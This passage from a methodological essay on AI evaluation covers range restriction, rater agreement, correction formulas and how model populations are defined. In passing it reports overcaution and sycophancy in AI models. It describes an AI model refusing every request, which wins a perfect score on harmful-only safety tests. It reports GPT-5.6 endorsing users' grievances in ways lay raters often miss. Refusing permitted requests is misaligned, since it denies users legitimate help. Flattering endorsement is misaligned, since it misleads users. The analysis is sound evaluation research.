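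Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64 before the questions that people found hard were removed. People did worst on logical deduction, for example, which models almost always got right. This may be a real difference in abilities, but selecting questions that made a model fail could have contributed. Where models are strong, writers may have needed more complicated questions to make any model fail, and people would then have found those questions harder too.

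### Test sets of harmful prompts

Filtering a test set by topic can change how models rank, even though the filter ignores their answers. Li found one example in WN18RR, a test of predicting relations between word meanings. On the benchmark's meanings, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.6 points on a measure of how often the right answer ranks above a wrong one. When Li added 71,094 meanings that the benchmark leaves out, ConvE led by 1.0 point. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs, and it disappeared when Li gave less weight to the rarer meanings.

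Safety tests often contain only harmful requests. The problem is more serious in these tests because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Harmfulness also doesn't vary across the requests, so its spread ratio is zero and no analysis of the results can estimate how refusal depends on harmfulness.

In the invented example below, each request has a harmfulness from 0 to 10, and a model's chance of refusing rises with harmfulness along an S-shaped curve. Model P refuses half the requests at a harmfulness of 5, and its curve is steep. Model Q refuses half at a harmfulness of 1, and its curve is half as steep. Model R refuses everything.

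| Request | P refuses | Q refuses | R refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0) | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Borderline (4) | 27% | 82% | 100% |
| Plainly harmful (9) | 98% | 98% | 100% |

On a test set of only plainly harmful requests, P and Q score the same and R scores highest. If the test set also includes an equal number of harmless requests, and answering those counts as correct, P scores 99%, Q 80% and R 50%. The correlation between harmfulness and refusal is 0.98 for P and 0.65 for Q. It is undefined for R, because R refuses every request.

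Borderline requests help show where each model starts refusing. A user might ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, either to avoid an accident or to cause one. Models that agree on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests can differ greatly on borderline ones. People can too, so several people need to judge each borderline request before researchers score a refusal as right or wrong. Researchers should also keep the results for each kind of request separate, because in a test with nine harmful requests for every harmless one, a model that refused everything would score 90%. They can see the negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones only if they measure both.

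Plainly harmful requests may also be uninformative because models respond to them in the same way. Land and Bikel dropped items that every model answered identically, and a large share of these were safety items. This evidence is indirect, since many of their safety items required models to choose the better of two answers rather than respond to a request. Developers of safety tests can restore some variation by using jailbreaks, but if they collect jailbreaks that worked on one model, that model and related models will look less safe than equally robust models with different weaknesses.

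### Searching for examples that break the pattern

The filters described so far were meant to improve a test. Researchers can also search for a subset of examples on which a known correlation fails, such as the positive correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this positive correlation often results from pooling different kinds of examples. Its method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for subsets where the correlation does not hold. According to Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, such as a hospital, and tested them on data from another. He then looked for examples in the second setting that the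 models most accurate in the first tended to get wrong.

Chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest, or with conditions of the lining of the lungs. According to Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, the model that was best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data.

These results are compatible with a positive correlation overall. For example, if each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes with a loss of 0.5 points on 30% of the new patients and a gain of 1.2 points on the other 70%, accuracy over all the new patients rises by 0.69 points. A hospital that treats both groups should choose the model with the higher average accuracy, unless errors on the smaller group are especially harmful. A clinic that treats only the smaller group should not choose that model.

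Selecting examples can produce such a subset even when no real relationship exists. Suppose 1,000 models answer 2,000 examples completely at random. By chance, about half the examples will have a slightly negative correlation with ordinary accuracy. If a researcher keeps that half, the small correlations add up, and the models' accuracy on it will correlate at about −0.62 with their ordinary accuracy. With new models, the correlation would be zero. Li describes it as a form of circular analysis to score models on items chosen using the same models' outputs. To avoid this, researchers can select the examples with some of the models and calculate the correlation with others, preferably from different families.

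A negative correlation that persists in new models is not due to chance, but it may be due to wrong labels. Better models disagree with a wrong label more often, so labelling errors should be concentrated among the examples that better models get wrong. Land and Bikel use this pattern to find errors in benchmarks, and 95% of their 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. The same reasoning applies to X-rays, but the 95% figure does not, because their items were text questions. Salaudeen and colleagues set aside the examples that models most often misclassified, to avoid confusing difficult cases with misleading shortcuts. That should also remove wrong labels that nearly every model contradicts, but it could miss those that weak models match by accident.

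The case for hidden structure is strongest when researchers can describe the subset without looking at the models' answers. For example, doctors can identify patients with a lung-lining condition in advance, recheck the diagnoses, and test new models on new patients from the same group. If models with higher average accuracy still do worse on those patients, they have a real weakness that the average concealed.

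## Studies that use only expert raters

Evaluators usually hire experts to judge difficult answers, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray. Studies that use only experts can be narrow in three ways that are easy to confuse. If all the raters are experts, researchers can't find out how expertise relates to the accuracy of ratings. If all the answers are good, agreement statistics fall even though the raters are just as careful. And if the experts learned the same standards, they may agree closely without representing the other people an AI system affects.

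These problems need different remedies, because adding lay raters doesn't make the answers more varied, and adding poor answers doesn't show how lay people would judge the answers.

### How agreement statistics depend on the answers

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

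Suppose each rater's errors have a variance of 1. If answer quality has a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If researchers keep only good answers, whose quality has a variance of 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, and the difference between two raters' scores for the same answer still has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. This calculation applies the earlier formula for restricted reliability to raters instead of tests.

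Cohen's kappa (κ) is for two raters who sort answers into categories. It measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label answers as safe or unsafe, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 82% of answers, whatever share of them is unsafe. If half the answers are unsafe, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.64. If only 5% are unsafe, both raters say "safe" so often that chance agreement is 76%, and κ falls to 0.25. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted κ, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

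Raters can be highly reliable without giving the same scores, as Tinsley and Weiss explain for psychologists in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*. If one rater always scores two points below another, they rank the answers identically but never agree. Some versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) count that constant gap as error and others ignore it, so a study needs to state which version it used.

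Personnel psychologists encountered the problem of narrow samples in ratings of employees. Sackett, Laczo and Arvey (2002) examined how range restriction lowers the measured agreement between supervisors who rate the same people. LeBreton, Burgess and colleagues suggested in *The Restriction of Variance Hypothesis and Interrater Reliability and Agreement* (2003) that range restriction had also distorted research on managers, which seemed to show that their bosses, colleagues and subordinates rated them very differently. If most of the managers performed about equally well, their raters could have disagreed this much even while applying the same standards.

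### Close answers and distant ones

The same pattern appears when people and language models judge AI answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. Leaving out ties, two people agreed on 81% of comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85%. But GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4, so the 85% average is a poor guide to how well a judge can tell today's leading models apart.

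Newer studies measure the gap for each pair of answers. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI agents rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides. GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100, and people chose the better of two slides in 2,990 comparisons, excluding ties. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 gave the higher score to the slide that the person chose.

| Gap between the two scores | GPT-5.4 scored once | Average of three scorings |
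|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The gap is calculated from GPT-5.4's scores, so a small gap can mean either that the slides were equally good or that the scores missed a real difference in quality. Averaging three scorings reduces random error but does not correct consistent errors.

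*ReFigBench* also reports that GPT-5.4 agreed with people more often (72.4%) than two people agreed with each other (59.1%, on 154 pairs). The 72.4% excludes ties. If the 59.1% includes them, it is fairer to compare it with GPT-5.4's agreement when ties count as a third outcome, which was 51% to 53%.

People's preferences also weaken when answers are close in quality. For *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, two readers compared pairs of answers to 90 questions and agreed in 66.7% of cases. When two answers differed by 0.1 on the benchmark's measure of quality, the readers preferred the higher-scoring one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% when there was no difference. *Chronologic* deliberately included pairs with small gaps, so the 66.7% depends as much on the mix of pairs as on the readers.

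Experts also agree less on hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by how much language models disagreed about their labels. Experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts where models mostly agreed, but on only 60% of those where models disagreed. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell by a similar amount. Researchers who used only the contested texts could therefore easily blame low agreement on incompetent raters rather than on the difficulty of the texts.

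Low agreement on close answers does little harm if the aim is to rank answers over a wide range. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small language models as judges of pairs of texts, showing each pair in both orders. On school texts that teachers had ranked by readability, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the rankings built from their verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was consistent on 46% of pairs in the quarter that were furthest apart and 9% in the quarter that were closest, and the distant pairs were enough to recover most of the order.

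Brocai and Becker repeated the test on student essays. Over the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Twelve points from six judges is a small sample, but the difference is large. Brocai and Becker recommend choosing prompts that produce answers of varied quality, because the differences in quality are small when every model answers a prompt well or every model answers it badly. They accept that close pairs matter more when the task is to rank leading models. Someone choosing between two such models needs the agreement rate for close pairs, even if it is low.

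### Selecting answers because raters disagreed

Researchers sometimes study contested answers separately, and this selection can make an AI judge look better than people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three studies of AI judges in software engineering. In one, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, from 0 to 4. For nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The ratings of these messages had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24 to 0.40, depending on the criterion. (Alpha is a chance-corrected measure like κ that works for any number of raters.)

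Some of those messages are ambiguous, but others are in the group because a rater made a mistake. Selecting messages by disagreement guarantees low agreement among the raters whose ratings were used to select them. An AI judge has an advantage over them because its errors didn't affect the selection.

He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the AI's role. For code summaries with three human ratings each, they held out one rating and called a summary contested if the other two differed. The held-out rater then showed the same apparent superiority that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging whether the summaries were adequate. Across all the items in each of the three studies, the best AI judge agreed with the pooled human ratings less than a held-out rater did.

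### Experts and lay people rating the same replies

Researchers can learn what expertise contributes only if experts and non-experts rate the same answers. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, did this with GPT-5.6's replies to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. Two raters from a university counselling program judged 60 of the 90 replies, and 94 American adults rated all 90, with about three people per reply. Both groups looked for three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of events or of other people.

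| Behaviour | Agreement between experts (weighted κ) | Agreement between lay raters (ICC) | Expert-confirmed cases that most lay raters noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

These forms of weighted κ and the ICC are different statistics, but they usually give similar values, so a rough comparison is fair. The 60% is 18 of 30 cases, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. The 30 cases include only those that both experts marked. These were probably the clearer ones, so lay raters may miss subtler endorsement more often.

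Chi and colleagues deliberately chose replies with both high and low endorsement, which probably raised agreement on endorsement above what ordinary replies would give. This is range enhancement, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a similar warning about the 300 answers that people rated for it. Range enhancement can't explain the experts' advantage over the lay raters, who rated replies from the same pool. The experts' shared training might explain part of it, since two people from one program may apply the same conventions.

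Averaging helps lay raters if their errors are independent. The reliability of the average of *k* ratings is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.08, the average of eight lay ratings has a reliability of 0.41, about the same as one expert's rating of endorsement. But if most lay people overlook the same kind of endorsement, averaging their ratings will not correct the error.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) made a similar comparison using 200 conversations in which people, not models, wrote the supportive replies. Three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers answered 21 questions about empathy, though not every question applied to every conversation. The median weighted κ between experts was 0.58, and crowdworkers were less reliable. Experts agreed most on things visible in the text, such as practical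 advice (0.77), and much less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Across the questions, agreement between experts correlated at 0.67 with agreement between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at only 0.17 with agreement between experts and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers' disagreements with experts were therefore not simply concentrated on the questions where experts disagreed with each other. One possible reason is that crowdworkers paid for short tasks tend not to read long instructions.

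### When lay ratings add only error

Using only expert raters is most justified when answers are technical and either right or wrong. Lay raters who can't follow a proof may score it by how confident it sounds or how it is laid out. This adds variance to the ratings that is unrelated to whether the proof is correct.

Suppose three experts rate an answer, each with an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of 0.33. Adding three lay raters with error variances of 9 and giving all six equal weight raises that variance to 0.83, so the larger panel is less accurate. The average is even less accurate if the lay raters all prefer the same confident style, because then their errors don't cancel out.

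Experts can still disagree widely. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), biomedical experts checked whether answers stated particular claims. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for sepsis and 0.52 for cardiology, but 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology. These figures alone can't show whether the immunologists had different standards, faced harder claims or saw too few claims of one kind. The immunology figure is also based on only 16 claims. Before replacing the experts, researchers would need to compare how varied the claims were in each field.

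### Agreement without representation

Experts who share a bias can have high agreement statistics, because these statistics don't separate shared bias from real differences between answers. Suppose real quality contributes a variance of 2 to the ratings, the experts' shared preferences 2, and individual error 1. The ICC is 4/5, the same 0.80 as in the earlier example. But an expert's rating correlates with quality at only 0.63, compared with 0.82 if the experts had no shared preferences.

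Safety ratings are vulnerable to a restricted range of raters because people differ in what they find harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used ratings of AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them to simulate the small panels common in safety work. It drew five raters from one demographic group and five from everyone else, 100 times for each image. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images as harmful than panels of men did, depending on the type of harm. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other panels marked as safe. Age made little difference for explicit or violent images, so which groups a panel needs to include depends on the type of harm.

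The images in this collection also have ratings from trained experts, according to *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), so researchers can compare expert verdicts with those of each group. Researchers can make similar comparisons with DICES-990, which *SimBench* (2025) describes as a set of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, with safety ratings from 173 people in the United States and India. Each question has about 70 ratings on average, so researchers can check whether raters disagree between two groups or within both.

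*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that disagreement between raters is often information rather than noise, and that a majority vote can discard the views of the people most exposed to a harm. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a joke is demeaning, but much less so for whether two chemicals explode on contact, because that answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

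Some everyday questions have no expert answer. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) asked people what somebody should do in ordinary situations, such as a conflict at work. Ten annotators from a pool of 550 judged each scenario. Of the 25 models tested, the largest almost always favoured the annotators' choice when it was unanimous, but when consensus was below 90%, these models' agreement with the majority levelled off in the low to mid 80s per cent. All the models stayed confident even when people were split almost evenly. A panel of two or three like-minded experts might have been unanimous on those scenarios, which would have made the models' confidence look justified.

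### Matching the panel to the question

An expert-only panel is the right choice for estimating whether answers are correct, provided the experts can tell. The panel's narrow range of expertise is not a problem here, because the target population is the answers, and the raters are used only to measure them.

Using only expert raters is the wrong choice for studying how well ordinary users can oversee an AI system. Chi and colleagues' experts could identify replies that endorsed a user's grievances, but only a study with lay raters could measure how often users would miss them. GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more when told to act as a friend than as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

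A study of experts alone also can't show how the benefit of AI help varies with skill. Suppose an assistant raises beginners' accuracy from 50% to 75% and experts' from 90% to 91%. A study of experts would correctly find their one-point gain but miss the beginners' 25-point gain. Researchers couldn't safely extrapolate to beginners from the small differences in skill among the experts either, because the relation between skill and benefit probably curves as accuracy approaches 100%.

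Comparing a study of experts with a separate study of non-experts is a poor substitute for including both groups in one study. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their graduate students on 85% of untied comparisons and with the public voters on Chatbot Arena on 87%. These similar rates are only weak evidence that expertise hardly matters, because the voters asked their own questions and saw answers from a different set of models. If those answers were further apart in quality, GPT-4 could have agreed just as often with less careful judges. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by having people of varied skill rate the same answers.

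## Corrections and better sampling

Researchers who know how much selection narrowed their sample can reverse the earlier formulas to estimate the correlation in the target population. They can also reduce the need for correction by choosing a more varied sample. Both approaches require them to define the target population, which is harder when studying AI models than when studying people.

### What counts as a population of models

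The applicants for a job are a defined population, and the employer can test them all and calculate the standard deviation of their scores. Nobody has a comparable list of AI models. Developers decide which models exist, and anyone can slightly retrain an open model and publish the result. If a thousand people did this with the same model, a correlation over "all models" would largely describe that model and its near-copies.

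The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo develops this point in *AI Evaluation* (2014), which argues that psychometrics works for people because psychologists specialised it for them, whereas evaluators of AI face a "machine kingdom" of every possible cognitive system, whether artificial, biological or a mixture. His *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019) adds that a correlation between tasks depends on both the tasks and the population. He analysed 23 programs entered in a video-game competition and found an average correlation of 0.106 between 245 game levels. He had no control over which programs entered, so other entrants could have produced a different figure.

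When Hernández-Orallo split the programs into smaller groups of similar ability, the average correlation fell. The narrower range of ability explains this better than the smaller samples, to which he attributed it, because a small sample mainly makes a correlation less certain. He himself observes that the variance within each group accounts for most of the pattern.

To get a population that didn't depend on developers' choices, he also generated 256 short programs at random and tested them on 256 simple artificial worlds. In one version, the average correlation between worlds was 0.004. Such a population is easy to define, but its correlations have little practical use because nobody wants to deploy random programs.

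In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues therefore proposed measures that don't require a population of systems. They plotted each system's success rate against task difficulty and defined its capability as the area under the curve. If difficulty comes from the task itself, such as its length, testing other systems doesn't change the result. The result does depend on the other systems when difficulty is defined as the share of systems that fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, had a language model rate 16,108 questions, and estimated the abilities of each of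 15 models separately.

With such scales, a model's score no longer depends on which other models researchers tested, so standard deviations and slopes are comparable between studies. But correlations still depend on which models a study includes.

One reply to Hernández-Orallo's argument is that the decision being made determines the population. If a regulator plans to apply a test to every model above a certain amount of training compute, those models are the population, including near-copies if the rule covers them. This reply is convincing about which models a correlation should describe, but it doesn't provide the population's standard deviation, and the regulator can't measure the spread of models that nobody has built yet.

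The choice of population can even change a correlation's sign. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared open models' scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The rank correlation was about 0.50 over all 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but −0.64 over a subset of 188 that overrepresented well-known models. Sha and Zhao suggest choosing which correlation to use based on the decision being made. Someone choosing among models of similar size should expect a higher score on one test to come with a lower score on the other, while someone considering a much larger model should expect higher scores on both.

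The principle is sound, but their results undermine the first half of the advice. After they controlled for size, the correlation was still positive (0.32) on the full leaderboard and still negative (−0.625) in the subset. Size therefore can't explain the change of sign, and someone choosing among all the leaderboard's models of one size should expect the scores to rise together. The negative correlation describes the 188 models in the subset, and could have arisen if models become well known for their overall scores, because the subset would then be selected on the sum of the scores.

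### Reversing the direct formula

If researchers selected models directly on X and found a correlation of r′, the correlation in the target population is

r = r′ / √(r′² + u²(1 − r′²))

The ratio shortcut also works in reverse. In the earlier example, where a study kept the top 10% of cases, the restricted correlation of 0.48 gives a ratio r′/√(1 − r′²) of 0.547. Dividing by the *u* of 0.41 gives 1.33, which corresponds to the original correlation of 0.80.

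The formula needs only one figure from outside the sample, the standard deviation of X in the target population. But it still assumes a linear relationship with even scatter, including over a range where the researchers have no data.

Correction also widens the uncertainty. With eight independent models, the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.34 to 0.89. Correcting both ends changes it to about −0.66 to 0.98, which rules out almost nothing. With 50 independent models, the corrected interval would run from 0.50 to 0.91. An interval that includes zero before correction still includes zero afterwards, so correction can't make an undetectable relationship detectable.

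These intervals treat *u* as known. The table shows what happens to an observed correlation under different assumptions about it.

| Observed correlation | *u* = 0.9 | *u* = 0.7 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

A researcher who assumes *u* is 0.5 when it is 0.9 would report a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.33, making a weak relationship look fairly strong.

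Errors of this size are easy to make with AI models. Ho and colleagues list capability estimates for 17 notable models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5. The standard deviation is 0.37 for all 17 and 0.16 for the best eight. A study of those eight would therefore have a *u* of 0.42, and the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.48 to 0.79. If the target population leaves out the five weakest models, *u* rises to 0.64 and the corrected correlation is only 0.65. A researcher could therefore raise a disappointing correlation by adding old models to the target population without testing any of them.

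### When selection was indirect or hidden

To correct for indirect selection, which Thorndike called Case 3, researchers replace *u* with 1/*u* in the indirect formula and use the correlations from their sample. They need the spread ratio of the selection variable Z and Z's sample correlations with X and Y.

In the earlier example, a study keeps only the top 10% of models by compute. Within that sample, benchmark scores correlate at 0.25 with safety scores and 0.65 with compute, and safety scores correlate at 0.23 with compute. The Case 3 correction recovers the original correlation of 0.50 between benchmark and safety scores. The direct correction, which uses the benchmark's own spread, gives only 0.41.

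Case 3 is the right method here, but its result can change a lot with sampling error. The 0.23 is an estimate, and in a sample of 20 models it could easily have come out at 0 or 0.45. The corrected correlation would then have been 0.14 or 0.68.

The Pearson-Lawley method corrects for selection on several variables at once. Researchers use the sample to estimate how the other variables depend on the selection variables, along with the residual variances and covariances. They combine these estimates with the variances and covariances of the selection variables in the target population to estimate the correlations there. The method requires a record of every variable that influenced selection. A group that chose open models by compute, release date and size could provide one. Outsiders could not provide one for developers' release decisions, which may depend on unpublished safety tests.

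The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 for selection that depends partly on unrecorded influences. A common example is a study of wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. The first step is to predict each case's chance of selection from its recorded traits, using the excluded cases as well. A case selected despite a low predicted chance probably had something unrecorded in its favour. If these unrecorded influences follow a bell curve, released models that had a 10% chance of release had an average unrecorded advantage of about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for those that had a 90% chance. The second step adds this expected advantage as a predictor in the regression of Y on X.

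Heckman's method corrects the slope, which hidden selection may have distorted, whereas the Pearson-Lawley method assumes that the slopes on the selection variables are already right. Heckman's method requires information about the excluded cases and an assumption about the distribution of the hidden influences. In practice, it also requires a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, such as a launch date that a developer fixed for business reasons. Outsiders rarely know enough about withheld models to use the method. Developers do, but they can usually test those models directly, which is better than any correction.

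### The dispute over overcorrection

Personnel psychologists have corrected for restriction of range for decades and still disagree about when to do it. For a long time, their standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive tests and job performance was 0.51. John Hunter calculated it from several hundred studies of an American government test battery, using a *u* of 0.67. In 1989, a committee of the American National Research Council objected that Hunter had treated the whole workforce as the applicant pool for every job. People who apply to be engineers, for instance, probably vary less in test scores than workers as a whole.

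Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. They argued that analysts had systematically overcorrected. Many of the original studies had tested current employees who had not been hired using the test. Selection on the test was therefore indirect, which usually narrows the range only slightly. The algebra supports this. If a firm hires the top 10% of applicants on a criterion that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the test's *u* is 0.89. Sackett and colleagues recommended making no correction unless researchers have a credible estimate of *u*.

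The correction accounts for only part of the change. With a *u* of 0.67, the direct formula would raise 0.31 only to 0.44. Another difference is that the 0.51 applied to jobs of medium complexity.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that current employees have also been through selection, which can narrow their scores by more than Sackett and colleagues had assumed. This could happen if employers hire on a measure very similar to the test. If a firm hires the top 10% on a measure that correlates at 0.8 with the test, *u* would be 0.68, almost the same as Hunter's figure. Critics also objected that leaving a correlation uncorrected means assuming that *u* is 1.

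Sackett and colleagues answered that they support correction when researchers have the necessary information about applicants. They objected to it in meta-analyses, where the original studies often don't report how employees were hired. They maintained that indirect selection usually has a small effect, so skipping the correction is the smaller error.

Both sides accept the formulas but disagree about *u*. Sackett and colleagues have the better general rule, because correcting with a guessed *u* can raise a correlation far more than the evidence justifies. Their critics are right that the uncorrected figure is probably somewhat low. Researchers who study AI models can avoid choosing between overcorrecting and undercorrecting by publishing the uncorrected correlation together with the corrected values for the highest and lowest plausible *u*. They should also avoid using a *u* from a study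 that selected its models differently.

### Choosing more varied models

Data from the whole range are better than a correction because they also show whether the relationship is a straight line. The easiest way to widen a sample is to add older and smaller models. Sha and Zhao tested a version of this on SWE-bench Verified, using a statistic that estimates the number of independent ways the benchmark distinguishes between AI agents. Adding one early agent to a group of recent ones raised the statistic in 86% of trials. But a single model far from the others can dominate a correlation, as the outlying translation systems did, so it is safer to add several models that fill the gap between it and the rest.

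Training checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, are another source of variety. Checkpoints from one run share an architecture and training data, so they differ in capability mostly because of the amount of training. They are useful for studying how a safety property changes as one model improves, but even a hundred of them provide evidence about only one run. The relationship between capability and the safety property may also differ within a run and across finished models. Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships within individual networks that disappeared when they pooled several networks.

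Adding existing models to a sample leaves capability and safety training correlated, because the developers with the most compute may also do the most safety work. Researchers can separate the two by training models themselves. For example, they could take base models of four sizes and give each size the same three amounts of safety training. Size and safety training would then be uncorrelated among the 12 models, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each on a benchmark score. Because they assign the safety training themselves, they could also show that it changes the score, which a correlation across existing models cannot show. Training large models this way is expensive, and results from small ones may not carry over to them.

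Deliberately sampling a wide range gives precise slope estimates but inflates correlations. The correction formula can also correct this inflation, with a *u* above 1, and it is safer here because the researchers have data from the whole target range and beyond.

### How many models to test

Perlitz and colleagues give the most specific advice on comparing benchmarks. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the whole range of sizes, architectures and training methods. They also recommend reporting agreement at several bandwidths, such as averages over groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, and comparing a new benchmark with the combined results of several established ones to reduce the influence of any one test. In their data, better selection of models reduced the standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.20, and following all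 their main recommendations reduced it to 0.10.

They also replace fixed thresholds for "high" agreement with a relative one. A benchmark passes if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This adjusts for a narrow range, since all the benchmarks are compared on the same models. But a benchmark could also pass because the others are equally poor.

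Ten models are a bare minimum. When two tests are unrelated, a rank correlation over ten independent models has a standard error of about 0.33. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark, which brings that standard error below about 0.1. Few studies of expensive safety tests can include that many models. Random sampling also has a limitation, because a random draw from a list full of near-copies will contain many of them.

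Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie cited the ten-model advice in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026). They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks ranged from rewriting a text more persuasively to talking a simulated person into donating money. They chose the models to cover a wide range of capability rather than at random, so it is unclear which population their averages describe. They calculated a standard error of about 0.27 for each correlation, which is small enough to tell strong agreement from none.

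The eight reliable tests had an average rank correlation with each other of 0.25 across all 15 models, 0.35 across the ten run locally, and 0.00 across the five frontier models accessed through APIs. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall figure only to 0.29, so measurement error was not the main reason for the weak agreement.

The drop to zero may reflect a narrower range of scores among the frontier models rather than a failure of the tests at the frontier. If the five frontier models' scores had 0.3 times the spread of the full sample, the direct formula would reduce the correlation from 0.25 to 0.08. The published interval around the zero, −0.16 to 0.19, includes that value. That interval is too narrow as a guide to frontier models in general, because it comes from resampling the test items and ignores the uncertainty from having only five models. Refusals also contributed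 to the drop, because the researchers scored them as zero persuasion. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, declined every round of one game.

Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that, whatever the cause, regulators should ask which tasks a developer used and how it scored refusals. Their reason is that regulation mainly concerns the most capable models, and the choice of test may largely determine which of these looks most persuasive.

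### Resampling by family

The usual formula for a standard error treats every model as independent. Suppose a study has ten families of five models each, and differences between families account for 80% of the variance in both scores. If the two scores are unrelated, the 50 models provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would then be about as likely to arise by chance as a correlation of 0.3 among 50 independent models.

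Resampling by family, as Desai and colleagues did, gives a more realistic interval. A program draws 31 families at random from their 31, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation using every model from each family drawn. It repeats this thousands of times (5,000 in one of their tests), and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one large family is responsible for a correlation, the results will vary widely, because some draws omit that family and others include it several times.

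Resampling families produces too few combinations for a trustworthy interval when there are only five or six families, as in most studies of frontier models. It also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a family with 20 models still has 20 times the influence of a family with one. Researchers can check for this by giving each family equal weight. They also have to decide what counts as a family when one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's.

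Similarity within a family also matters when a developer privately tests many variants and publishes only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates how large a lead must be to count as real. The required lead grows with the number of hidden variants but shrinks when their scores are closely correlated, since similar variants tend to benefit from chance on the same questions. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors too high if their errors were independent, but only about one if the errors correlated at 0.75.

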